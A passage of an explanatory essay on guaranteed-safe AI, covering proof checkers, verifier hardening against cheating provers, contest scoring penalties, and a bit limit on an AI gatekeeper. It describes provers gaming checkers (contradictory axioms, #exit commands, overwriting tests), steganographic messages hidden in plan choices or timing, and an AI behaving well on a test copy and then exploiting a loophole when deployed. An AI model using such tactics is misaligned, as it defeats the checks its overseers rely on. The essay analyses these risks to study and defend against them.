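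Jia and Rinard conclude that a verifier must model rounding accurately or conservatively. A conservative verifier could give each sum a range wide enough to cover the results of every order of addition. In the example above, the range would run from 0 to 1, so with a limit of 0.5 the verifier would reject the controller. A fixed safety margin of 0.0001 would not have been enough. PyRAT's developers say their tool already handles rounding soundly on ordinary processors, but they don't say so for graphics processors, which most of the leading tools use.

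Engineers can avoid much of this by keeping neural networks out of the deployed system. Tegmark describes an experiment in which researchers trained a network to add binary numbers, then used an automated tool to translate what it had learned into Python. They proved in Dafny that the program adds any two numbers correctly. He calls this a toy example, and a grid controller would be much harder to translate. If someone did translate one, the certificate could again be a logical proof about ordinary code.

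### Is this the machine in the proof?

Contest organizers reward the same proof they check. A gatekeeper checks a proof about a machine, and someone then has to establish that the machine on site is the one described in the proof. This is sometimes called the binding problem. Andrew Dickson argues that there is no straightforward way to solve it, because the circuits might contain a backdoor or a manufacturing defect that the proof doesn't cover.

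Ammann replies that cryptography can tie a certificate to a particular system. For software, the certificate can include a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the program. The gatekeeper recalculates the hash before loading the program. To convince outsiders, a chip can use a secret key to sign a message containing the hash of the program it is running, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Ammann suggests that flexHEG, a design for chips that can enforce agreed rules on AI and prove that they do, could support this.

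The method is reliable for files but less so for the chip, since a chip with a hidden backdoor could sign the same message. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want hardware, from sensors to processors, that comes with physics-based proofs and is guaranteed to reveal tampering. Some devices would erase their secret keys if anyone interfered with them. Attackers have already broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical weaknesses in the hardware. In the Rowhammer attack, for example, a program reads one row of memory so often that bits change in the next row. Tamper detection wouldn't help against a backdoor built in at the factory, so someone would still have to inspect the chips or trust the manufacturer.

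ARIA's thesis treats the problem as open. It says several fields, including supply-chain security and zero-knowledge proofs, could help but need further work. Zero-knowledge proofs let a company prove that a system has some property without revealing its design, but they also have their own trusted base. Developers use verification tools to check the programs behind these proofs, and TBTL lists several that rely on cvc5. At least two of them use the part of cvc5 that had the bug with 2x + y = 4.

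The grid has no hash. If a maintenance crew replaces part of a transmission line with thinner cable, the program, chip and certificate will all still match, but the line will no longer carry the 100 MW that the proof assumes. The engineers will find out only if someone updates the records or measures the line.

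## Which defences limit a prover that looks for loopholes?

A sounder verifier has fewer loopholes, and some researchers attack their own checkers before a model can. Contest organizers make the search for loopholes less rewarding by penalizing wrong answers. Proponents of guaranteed-safe AI have suggested a stricter defence, which would let the AI give only the one acceptable answer or no answer, leaving it less room to use any loophole it finds.

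### When guessing pays

PutnamBench doesn't penalize rejected proofs, so a prover loses nothing by submitting whatever might pass. SV-COMP, the software verification competition, penalizes wrong answers heavily. According to Beyer and Strejček, since 2021 a tool has earned 2 points for a correct True and lost 32 for a wrong one, while a correct False has earned 1 point and a wrong one has lost 16. A tool that gives no answer scores 0.

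Suppose a tool estimates a probability c that a program has the property. Answering True scores 2c − 32(1 − c) points on average, which is positive only if c is above 32/34, or about 94 per cent. Answering False has a positive average score only if the estimated probability of a violation is above the same threshold. If neither probability is that high, the tool scores better by not answering. The maximum scores imply that about two thirds of the C tasks, weighted by category, have the answer True, so a tool that always answered True would lose about 9 points per task.

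Where the rules require a witness, a right answer scores no points unless a validator confirms the witness. If a guessing tool could get only half its witnesses confirmed, it would need to be 97 per cent sure before answering True. Penalties left a tool called CSeq with −12,677 points in one category of the 2026 competition.

This deterrent depends on somebody noticing the error. VNN-COMP deducts 150 points for a wrong result and awards 10 for a correct one. If the organizers always knew the right answer, a tool would also lose points on average by guessing when its guesses were right less than about 94 per cent of the time. But if the organizers rely on competitors to find counterexamples, and competitors find them for only one in ten wrong "safe" verdicts, a tool gains on average from guessing "safe" whenever it is right more than 37.5 per cent of the time.

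A gatekeeper's designers could penalize the AI in training for certificates that turn out to be wrong. To deter it from a one-in-a-million risk, the penalty would have to be about a million times the reward, or ten million times if the designers caught only one error in ten. The AI would also receive this penalty so rarely that it might learn nothing from it.

### Goals that should never pass

To measure how often a checker accepts invalid proofs, designers can give the prover goals they know to be false, such as the negation of a theorem in Lean's library. Every accepted proof of such a goal exposes a fault in the checker, so nobody has to read the proof to decide whether it is genuine. This test would have revealed many of the LongCat model's tricks, because a contradictory axiom or an `#exit` command works as well on a false theorem as on a true one.

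If n independent attempts produce no false acceptance, the designers can be 95 per cent confident that the false-acceptance rate is below about 3/n. A bound of one in a million therefore takes about three million attempts, and it applies only to attempts like those tested. Lean will rarely accept random text, so the attempts should come from a strong prover searching for proofs that Lean will accept. Even then, the test could miss a prover that reports failure on goals it identifies as false and exploits loopholes only on goals that look true but are too hard for it to prove.

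SV-COMP already tests its validators on witnesses known to be wrong. People wrote some of these by hand, and verifiers produced others when they gave the wrong verdict on a program. For most other witnesses, the organizers settle the expected answer by a vote among the validators, provided at least two answer and at least 75 per cent of those agree.

SV-COMP's scoring also prevents a validator from doing well just because wrong witnesses are rare. Suppose 1 per cent of the correctness witnesses in a category are wrong, and a validator gets +2 for confirming a right one and −32 for confirming a wrong one. If scores were averaged over all witnesses, a validator that confirmed everything would get 0.99 × 2 − 0.01 × 32 = 1.66 points per witness. SV-COMP instead averages the scores for right and wrong witnesses separately and gives the two averages equal weight. The same validator then gets (2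 − 32)/2 = −15 points per witness, however rare the wrong ones are. A test of a gatekeeper should use the same rule, since most of the plans in an ordinary test would be harmless.

### Testing the verifier before training

Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, argues that developers should run such tests before they train a model on a verifier's verdicts. Ray built deliberately faulty checkers for arithmetic answers, short programs and requests to other software, then gave them many kinds of wrong answers. The faulty checkers accepted 83, 56 and 87 per cent of the wrong answers respectively, while stricter versions accepted none. Using only the verdicts, a simple search fooled the arithmetic checker within two tries in 94 of 100 trials.

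These bugs were planted, so the rates don't show how common bugs are in real verifiers. Ray also tested an existing tool, jsonschema, which accepted none of 80 wrong requests, but only because it couldn't read any of them. A checker that rejects everything passes every test made of false goals, so the tests must also include true goals.

False goals reveal faults in the checker but not omissions in the specification. Abrich (2026), in *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, looked for such omissions in two benchmarks that grade AI agents on office and everyday software. Abrich edited correct runs by hand. The verifiers always detected edits that left out requested work or entered a wrong value that mattered, but they often missed edits that added something nobody had asked for.

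In one AppWorld task, the agent must request payment from colleagues who haven't paid for a dinner. A run that sent one of the requests twice still passed. When the WorkArena verifier ran once, after the agent submitted the form, all 36 usable runs that filled in an extra field also passed. Three published training methods use sets of tasks that include the AppWorld one. They would give full reward to a run with the duplicate request, so training would neither encourage nor correct the mistake.

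A requirement that the town receive 120 MW from the grid has a similar gap, because it would accept a plan that also switched off a neighbouring town's reserve line. The repair was easy in AppWorld. Abrich added a check to each affected type of task to count the new records, which rejected all six duplicates and no correct runs. A power grid has far more things that a plan should leave alone. Abrich also wrote the edits after reading the verifiers' code, so the results show that these gaps exist but not how often agents run into them.

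### Weaker models as attackers

Automated attacks can test more cases. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (October 2026), Zeng, Zhong and colleagues tested whether a weaker model could repair verifiers well enough to resist stronger models. In a preliminary audit of 1,860 computer tasks, they had found 409 that an agent could pass without doing the work.

The method first moves the verifier to a separate environment, which receives only the files that the agent was supposed to produce. A weak model, acting as the attacker, then reads the verifier's code and looks for a way to cheat. If it succeeds, another copy of the model proposes a repair. The system accepts the repair only if old honest solutions still pass, an honest solver succeeds on a new attempt, and a review finds that the repair hasn't changed the task. The attacker then starts again on the repaired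 verifier.

GPT-5.6 Luna did the hardening for a benchmark called Terminal Bench. The researchers then had stronger models attack the result. These are the figures for Claude Opus 5 on 102 tasks:

| Version of the verifier | Honest attempts that passed | Successful attacks without the code | Successful attacks with the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 69.9% | 99.3% |
| Separate environment | 94.4% | 30.1% | 96.1% |
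| After 2 rounds | 92.8% | 18.3% | 76.8% |
| After 5 rounds | 91.8% | 13.1% | 72.9% |
| After up to 15 rounds | 91.2% | 12.1% | 63.1% |

Separation helped a lot against attackers who couldn't read the verifier's code, but hardly at all against those who could. Further repairs lowered the success rates of both kinds of attackers, though the gains became smaller. Letting the weak attacker read the code also mattered. When it couldn't, the finished verifiers still let through 91.2 per cent of attacks by Opus 5 with access to the code.

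One task shows why the rounds matter. The agent had to fix a bug in Astropy, an astronomy library. The weak attacker first replaced the tests with its own. After a repair, it disabled the function that compared results. When the verifier got its own comparison function, the attacker overwrote that too. Later attacks used made-up answers for the test cases or ended the tests early. Opus 5 failed in all three attempts against the final version, but it succeeded in all three against a version repaired only once, using attacks collected in advance.

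The checks on repairs protect honest work but let more attacks succeed. Without them, the share of attacks with the code that succeeded fell to 57.5 per cent, but only 71.2 per cent of honest attempts passed. An unchecked fixer will block cheats by blocking honest work as well, much as a wide over-approximation makes a gatekeeper safer by making it reject more plans.

The verifiers in this study ran tests on files and programs, which allows far more tricks than checking a proof in a small formal language. The 63.1 per cent therefore can't serve as an estimate for a gatekeeper. But proponents want their specifications and world models open to public audit, so an attacker could read them too, which makes the last column the relevant one. Repeated attack and repair made cheating much harder for a stronger model, but did not make it rare. Designers can go further with the proof checker and prove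 it sound. They have no such proof for the specification and the world model, so attack and repair may be the best method available for those.

### One answer or none

Contest organizers limit a prover's freedom by fixing the statement it has to prove. A gatekeeper can't fully do this, because the AI's own proposal is part of the statement. If many proposals meet the specification, the AI can choose among them for its own reasons. It might pick a plan whose last digits spell out a message to an accomplice, or to a copy of itself outside the gatekeeper. Hiding a message in an innocent-looking output is called steganography.

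Ammann's remedy in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* is the uniqueness requirement mentioned earlier, which limits the AI to one bit per use. The certificate for an answer a must establish

φ(a), and for every b, if φ(b) then b = a,

where φ now stands for everything required of the answer. Since no other answer would pass, the AI can only give this one or decline.

The limit is easy to extend to tasks with several acceptable answers. If k answers are acceptable, each use has k + 1 possible outcomes, including a refusal. N uses then have (k + 1)ᴺ possible sequences of outcomes. Choosing one sequence from that many conveys at most

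log₂ (k + 1)ᴺ = N·log₂(k + 1) bits.

| Acceptable answers per use | Bits per use | Bits in 1,000 uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 15 | 4 | 4,000 |
| 1,023 | 10 | 10,000 |
| 100 settings with 10 acceptable values each | about 332 | about 332,000 |

With 15 acceptable plans, 1,000 uses could carry 4,000 bits, or about 500 characters of plain text, enough for a persuasive paragraph or a short program. The last row is closer to a realistic grid plan, and its 332,000 bits are about 40,000 characters.

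The calculation counts everything that leaves the gatekeeper, including differences in presentation. If a plan lists 20 switching operations that can go in any order, the order alone can carry 61 bits unless the verifier requires a standard order. The certificate is a bigger problem because one answer can have countless valid proofs. The gatekeeper would have to check the proof and then destroy it, so outsiders could not audit it as hoped.

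### Objections to the bit limit

Information can also leave through side channels. If an observer can distinguish 60 different response times, timing can leak up to 5.9 bits per use, more than the choice among 15 plans. Designers can close this channel by always releasing the result at a fixed time. Paul Christiano suggested this in a forerunner of this idea, *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* (2010), though he later added that his scheme as a whole didn't work. A commenter on Ammann's post lists other side channels, including electricity use and researchers who might read a message in the AI's internal activity while studying it.

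Another commenter asked how much economically valuable work has provably unique answers, and nobody in the discussion offered an estimate. Ammann's fallback is to limit the AI's freedom of choice instead of removing it, by putting an upper bound on the choice's entropy, a measure of how many bits it can convey. The designers would then have to prove the bound, for instance by counting the acceptable answers. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) lists bounding hidden information in AI outputs as an open research question.

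Designers can also make an answer unique by asking for the best one. Infinitely many plans supply the town that needs 120 MW, but only one is cheapest, so the AI can no longer choose among them. However, the cheapest plan overloads the line on hot days, and if the specification only forbids overload, the cheapest plan is the blackout. A uniqueness proof stops the AI from picking a harmful plan on purpose, but it can't help when the best plan by the engineers' own criterion is harmful.

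The effect on people is harder to settle. For the proposal that people are safe from any message shorter than N bits, the commenter suggests different limits for different periods, since a thousand hostile bits in a minute could do more damage than a thousand in a year. The commenter also notes that drugs and diseases, like messages, affect people's minds. Designers would therefore have to verify separately that the physical surroundings are safe.

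A limit on bits also restricts how many choices the AI has without restricting how much depends on them. An AI that can only answer or decline could work faithfully for months and then decline an hour before a storm, when a grid's operators most need a plan, and that refusal uses only one bit. The limit therefore protects well against long hidden messages, where the AI needs many bits to do harm, but poorly where one well-timed refusal is enough. It is better suited to checking whether a chip design has a certain flaw than to running a grid.

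### Defences that need a second chance

Some of the contest defences work only because a contest can tolerate mistakes. In SV-COMP, a tool that proved 1,000 programs correct and then wrongly approved one faulty program would still have 1,968 of 2,001 possible points. If the programs were power-grid plans and the faulty one destroyed a transformer, the earlier correct proofs would not offset the damage.

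SV-COMP's penalties also don't apply while teams prepare. Beyer and Strejček describe a training phase in which teams can repeatedly submit new versions of their tools, and the organizers run them on public tasks and publish the results. In 2026 this took 7.5 million runs, compared with about 1.1 million for one complete execution of all the tools. Developers use the results to fix bugs, but a prover trained on them could learn which wrong answers pass. Even after the final run, teams can challenge a task, and the organizers exclude it from the scores if they have to change it.

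Repairing a checker after an exploit also works only if the damage can be undone. The Collatz bug and the hidden gaps in DeepSeek's proofs were found only after checkers had accepted bad proofs. Contest organizers can withdraw the points and rerun the benchmark, but a gatekeeper for irreversible actions has to catch the first exploit, even if nobody has seen one like it.

Defences that act before an output takes effect don't have this weakness. Several independent kernels can reject a bad certificate at the first attempt, and a bit limit restricts the AI from its first use. False goals and automated attacks need many failures, but designers can let those failures happen on a disconnected copy of the gatekeeper. What they learn depends on how closely the copy resembles the real system. If the AI can tell the difference, it can behave well on the copy and use a loophole only once, when it is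 connected to the grid. Scoring rules don't help much against that strategy if the one success also puts the AI beyond the reach of later penalties.

Many decisions on a grid are reversible, though. If a controller slightly misjudges the frequency, it can correct the error at the next step, and a runtime monitor can switch to the backup before any damage occurs. For such decisions, penalties and repairs should work about as well as they do in a contest. Operators could let the AI make the reversible decisions and keep the irreversible ones for themselves. But they would have to judge whole sequences of decisions as well as single steps. For example, an AI could use a little more of the stored energy each hour, with each step reversible on its own, and leave the town without a reserve on the evening it needed one.

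## Which claims for guaranteed-safe AI survive the comparison?

The strongest claim for guaranteed-safe AI, made by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, is that only proof can protect people from an AI far more capable than they are. Nora Ammann makes the weaker claim that a gatekeeper could let people get useful work out of a dangerous AI in fields that engineers understand well. The most modest claim is that AI-written proofs can make software and infrastructure much harder to attack. The contest record weakens the claim that only proof can protect people, leaves the gatekeeper claim largely untested, and fits the software claim fairly well.

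### Is proof the only protection?

In the subtitle of their 2023 paper, Tegmark and Omohundro call provably safe systems "the only path to controllable AGI" (artificial general intelligence). Their argument starts from Gödel's completeness theorem, under which a statement that is true in every situation that fits a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. Since computers have only finitely many states, Tegmark and Omohundro infer that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it. A sufficiently powerful AI may find it, and a malicious one would use it. Omohundro restated the point in a comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. He thinks a complex system without a safety proof is very likely to be unsafe, though he doesn't think formal verification makes safety easy.

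The theorem implies only that a property with no proof fails in some situation that fits the axioms, which may not be the real one. Suppose the axioms for the power grid specify only that a line's capacity is between 80 and 100 MW. Nobody can then prove that a load of 100 MW is safe, yet if the real capacity is always 100 MW, that load will never overheat the line. The lack of a proof does mean that a property fails when it concerns a computer that the axioms describe completely, because someone could in principle check every state, but the harm that people fear from AI mostly happens outside the computer.

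A violation can also be possible but too hard to find in practice. Anyone who guesses a 128-bit key can read the messages it protects, so nobody can prove that an outsider will never read them. But there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ such keys, and an attacker who tried a trillion trillion of them per second would need about 11 million years to try them all. Tegmark and Omohundro want safety proofs to model attackers as cryptographers do, so they would presumably accept this kind of bound, though it is weaker than the impossibility they promise.

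The argument also relies on no AI being able to prove a falsehood, but the Collatz case showed that checkers can accept a false proof. The plan lets AI write the code and the proof but not the checker. A very small, verified checker might avoid such errors, but the specification could still be wrong, as contest statements often were.

Contests can't show whether proof is the only path to safe AI, because they don't compare it with other kinds of protection. Tegmark and Omohundro say that anyone who prefers another approach should explain in detail how it guarantees success. This is fair, but their own guarantee depends on a specification and a model of the world, and nobody can prove that either matches reality.

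Their plan also requires a deployed system that people can verify, which they think will generally rule out neural networks. Tegmark wants networks to discover algorithms and write them out as ordinary programs with proofs. In the November 2025 talk *Provably Safe AI*, he reported that AI could produce both the program and the proof for 82 per cent of test specifications in Dafny, 44 per cent in Rust and 27 per cent in Lean. On the easier task of proving an existing program correct, success had risen from 68 to 96 per cent in a year. These rates measure success against the specifications as written, including any faulty ones. Tegmark also conjectures that more intelligent networks can write out a larger fraction of what they have learned. If he is wrong, people will still have to choose between a verified program and a network that does the job better.

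### Gatekeepers in fields that engineers understand

In her reply to critics, Ammann limits the approach to a certain range of AI capability. It is for AI that is too dangerous to interact with directly, because it might manipulate people, copy itself elsewhere or improve itself, but that cannot discover and exploit new physical principles by computation alone. The upper limit is sensible, since no world model can include physics that nobody knows. Within these limits, the gatekeeper is used to contain the AI, not to change its goals. Ammann argues that the approach deserves serious investment, but she doesn't claim that it will definitely succeed.

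Some of the contest record is less worrying for such a gatekeeper than it looks. Each formal statement in PutnamBench took little more than half an hour to produce, but engineers could spend years on the specification for one grid and then use it for every plan. Contest organizers have also shown that they can close most of the gaps around the kernel once they know about them.

Other parts are more worrying. The prover that exploited hidden gaps on PutnamBench had only 7 billion parameters, whereas Ammann's gatekeeper would face an AI she considers unsafe to talk to. Her strategy of specifying forbidden states can also miss a lot, as the blackout example showed. Mathematics contests provide no evidence on whether engineers can build a sound model of a grid. A working demonstration would provide some, and ARIA planned to fund one.

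### How ARIA changed its plans

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI V1.2* (2024), the programme's original thesis, proposed using frontier AI to help people build a gatekeeper that keeps an autonomous AI agent within agreed limits. The programme was to end with a proof of concept in at least one narrow domain. According to the revised thesis that Ammann wrote in May 2026, ARIA also hoped that such results would build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through gatekeepers. By then ARIA had changed direction several times:

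| Date | Change | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | ARIA stops a funding round for specialized AI, and £18 million moves from machine learning to tools for modelling and proof | General AI models had improved faster than expected |
| Early 2026 | ARIA drops its planned second round of projects on physical systems and turns to cybersecurity | Rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available |
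| May 2026 | The new thesis puts society's resilience ahead of establishing gatekeepers | Timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely |

The £18 million is almost a third of the programme's £59 million. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, who then directed the programme, said he would probably have selected no team from the cancelled round. He expected many of the abilities the round was meant to develop to arrive soon without it.

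ARIA's change of aims is not a concession that provers cheat. ARIA did not give contest gaming as a reason, and much of the strongest evidence for it appeared after the changes. Meituan published the LongCat results in March 2026, four months after ARIA moved the money, and the Collatz case came two months after the new thesis.

Dalrymple was optimistic partly because he thought feedback from a trusted kernel is much harder to "reward hack" than feedback from tests, since the AI has to prove its code correct for all cases. This rules out memorizing the answers to the tests, as some models did with the lists of trains. But LongCat's model gamed its reward without any fault in Lean's kernel, so Dalrymple's point holds only if the rest of the checker also stops the model from changing the statement to be proved or using axioms that aren't permitted.

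ARIA's latest funding call does take attackers seriously. According to the web page of Ammann's programme, one group of teams would build and verify security-critical components, and another would do adversarial evaluation. That seems the right lesson from the contests, whether or not ARIA had them in mind.

Evidence about gatekeepers will nevertheless arrive more slowly. First-round projects on physical systems are continuing, including one that interviewed more than 80 pharmaceutical supply chain workers and built mathematical models of the processes they described. Ammann still lists grid balancing among the later applications, but the programme ends in late 2027. The political reason for the change also matters. Even a perfect gatekeeper restrains only the AI systems people connect to it, so without an agreement it offers little protection from the others.

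### "Vaporware" and a bet about locks

In early 2025, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who doubts that useful guarantees are feasible, commented under Ammann's post, "It's vaporware!" He wanted a demonstration project instead of more papers and posts. Another commenter called this unfair because the 2024 paper was less than a year old, ARIA was funding projects to test its ideas, and no researcher the commenter knew of had promised major results so soon. Almost two years later, that defence is weaker for physical systems because ARIA has dropped the round that might have produced the demonstrations.

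Hatfield-Dodds had already bet on his view. *Provably safe AI worldview and projects*, a 2024 post, listed projects that proponents would like to see, including a mechanical lock that provably can't be picked. He staked $10,000 against $1,000 from a co-author of the 2024 paper that nobody would produce one. For the bet to continue, someone must have a formally verified design by the end of 2026. The proof must show that the lock can't be picked mechanically, and at least three matching locks must exist. Experts then have until the end of 2027 to try to pick it. The design must be public and allow for at least a thousand secure keys. If nobody makes a credible attempt, each side gives half its stake to charity.

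A lock is a good small test of the larger idea. Its makers need a specification of "picking", a model of how the metal parts behave, and a way to ensure that the manufactured lock matches the design. One participant in the discussion expected defining picking to be a large part of the difficulty, because any definition would have holes that its writers hadn't foreseen. But the makers of a lock avoid many of the problems of a power grid, because a lock doesn't have to keep a town supplied with electricity.

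The odds are weak evidence of how confident the proponent was. Leaving aside the charity outcome, someone who risks $1,000 to win $10,000 comes out ahead on average if their chance of success is above 1 in 11, or about 9 per cent.

The bet was still open in early December 2026, less than four weeks before the first deadline. Nobody seems to have announced such a lock, so Hatfield-Dodds will probably win. That would be modest evidence for his view. It would show that no project succeeded within two years, which could be due to lack of interest as much as to any flaw in the approach. A verified lock that experts picked within a week would have been much stronger evidence against the approach.

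### Verified software under attack

Proofs about software have a better record. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes a project by DARPA, the US military's research agency, to eliminate exploitable bugs. The project drew on seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system, unrelated to the kernel of a proof assistant). seL4's designers proved that its code does everything its specification requires, which rules out buffer overflows and several other common weaknesses. The paper also describes CompCert, a compiler proved to turn C programs into equivalent machine-level code.

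According to Ammann's summary, verified components such as seL4 withstood sustained attacks by professional testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. This is the best evidence in the field that a formal specification can keep out intelligent attackers. Kathleen Fisher, who led the project, now runs ARIA, which unsurprisingly sees promise in cybersecurity.

In HACMS, attackers faced a finished system, and the people who had written its proofs wanted it to be secure. In a contest, by contrast, the prover may gain from a misleading proof. Software that an AI writes and verifies could face both outsiders who attack the program and a prover that cuts corners in the proof.

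Verifying seL4 took 20 person-years, which explains why few people copied it. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Anthropic, working with the company Theorem, used Claude to prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years, and it sometimes had to patch the code before it could complete the proof.

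The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software by fuzzing. Each proof concerns an entry point, a small test program that passes an input to the library. Unlike fuzzing, the proof covers every input up to a size limit. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) gives the scope:

| Covered by the proofs | Not covered |
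|---|---|
| 239 entry points in 123 libraries | Code that these entry points don't reach |
| Every input under 64 MB | Larger inputs |
| Single-threaded test programs | Programs that run several threads at once |
| A model of a RISC-V processor and Linux | Differences between the model and real machines |
| Crashes, memory errors and failed assertions | Wrong results that cause none of these |

The result is still strong despite these limits. The proofs are about compiled code, so they don't depend on the compiler being correct. If someone had tried to prove the same property for lean-zip's archive reader, the attempt should have exposed both bugs that fuzzing found there, including the one in Lean's runtime.

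The specification is also unusually easy to check, because all the proofs establish much the same property. If Anthropic had needed 239 separate specifications, with the same error rate as PutnamBench's statements, about ten would have been wrong. Instead, people can carefully examine one definition of a normal exit and one model of the machine. A mistake in either would affect every proof, but a single definition is easier to correct.

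The proofs are too long for anyone to check by reading. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports a total that averages about 750,000 lines per entry point. The whole collection is almost 14 times as long as Anthropic's formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem, which already seemed long enough to hide a small exploit. Users therefore depend on the proof checker, as contest organizers do. Unlike a grid operator, though, they can also keep fuzzing the same entry points, and a single crash would show that a proof, or the model behind it, was wrong. The bugs Claude found are also reassuring, since a process that accepted everything would not have required patching them.

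The RISC-V processor is convenient for proofs, but far more computers use x86 chips, which are harder to model. Eight days after Anthropic's announcement, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented a machine-checked proof that covers an entire x86 program running as a Linux process. The two companies behind it believe it is the first published proof of its kind. They combined frontier models with guidance from human experts, and they also worked on the compiled program to keep the trusted base small. Proofs for widely used processors are thus becoming feasible, although this one covers a single program, which is far less than 123 libraries.

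Programs that do the wrong thing without crashing are a harder problem. A banking program that lets a customer withdraw the same money twice may run smoothly. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) explains that such logic bugs break implicit rules about how the software should work and rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. To prove that a program has no logic bugs, someone has to write down those rules, and they differ from one program to the next, so the advantage of a single shared specification disappears.

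### Where the errors can still be

Ammann predicted in 2026 that as proofs become easier to produce, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". The contest record supports this if the checker is sound, and making it sound took a good deal of repair work in 2026.

A dispute about libcrux, a verified cryptography library, supports the same conclusion. Its developer, Cryspen, said in February 2026 that nobody had found a bug in the verified code. Symbolic Software's *Cryspen Series* (2026) reported three in response. Two were in the mathematical specification of ML-KEM, an encryption method meant to withstand quantum computers, and the third was in a correctness proof that the documentation described as complete. This is one side's account of a bitter quarrel, but it fits an earlier warning from a commenter on *Provably safe AI worldview and projects* with experience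 of provable security, who said that in cryptography either the proof or the formal definition of security often turns out to be wrong.

In *The proof is in the spec*, from the verification company Runtime Verification, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) say the bottleneck in their trade has also moved from writing proofs to choosing specifications, models and assumptions. They discuss a case in which an Anthropic engineer had Claude Opus 5.5 formalize a software kit, mainly in Lean. A couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of fixes. They call this an excellent way to find bugs, but say it doesn't yet show whether the code is correct.

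Concentrating what people check reduces the kinds of things they must check, but not necessarily the amount. If AI agents verify a thousand times as much software, there may be a thousand times as many specifications. Ammann wants a small team to be able to audit the work of a much larger number of agents. Such audits will be easiest for properties like "never crashes", which many programs can share, and hardest for the particular rules of a bank or a power grid.

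Quinn Dougherty, who writes a newsletter on the field, bases a more modest case for the approach on this narrowing of possible errors. Commenting on Ammann's post, Dougherty argued that proofs about each component and each connection between components restrict errors to the gaps between the world and its model and between the world and the specification. Dougherty compares proof to one slice of Swiss cheese, which has holes but can cover the holes in other slices, and thinks this makes "guaranteed-safe AI" a misnomer. Dougherty mostly agrees with Hatfield-Dodds's criticisms but works on the approach anyway, partly because hardened infrastructure would slow down an AI that tried to take control. Another participant objected that Ammann's approach is not itself a slice, though it could be one part of a wider set of safety measures.

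Dougherty's position fits the contest record best, with one reservation. Dougherty calls the engineering of the components and connections straightforward, and each contest bug could be fixed. But there were many bugs, and several survived for years in heavily used software.

How much the narrowing helps depends on which weaknesses remain. Suppose a system has 20 possible weaknesses, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of being exploitable. The chance that an attacker can use at least one is 64 per cent. If proofs eliminate 18 of them, it falls to about 10 per cent. But if one of the remaining two is a specification with a 50 per cent chance of containing a usable gap, the same proofs reduce the risk only from 81 to about 53 per cent. The first calculation is probably closer to the truth for a library that must not crash, because its specification is short, while the second may be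 closer for an AI that runs a power grid.
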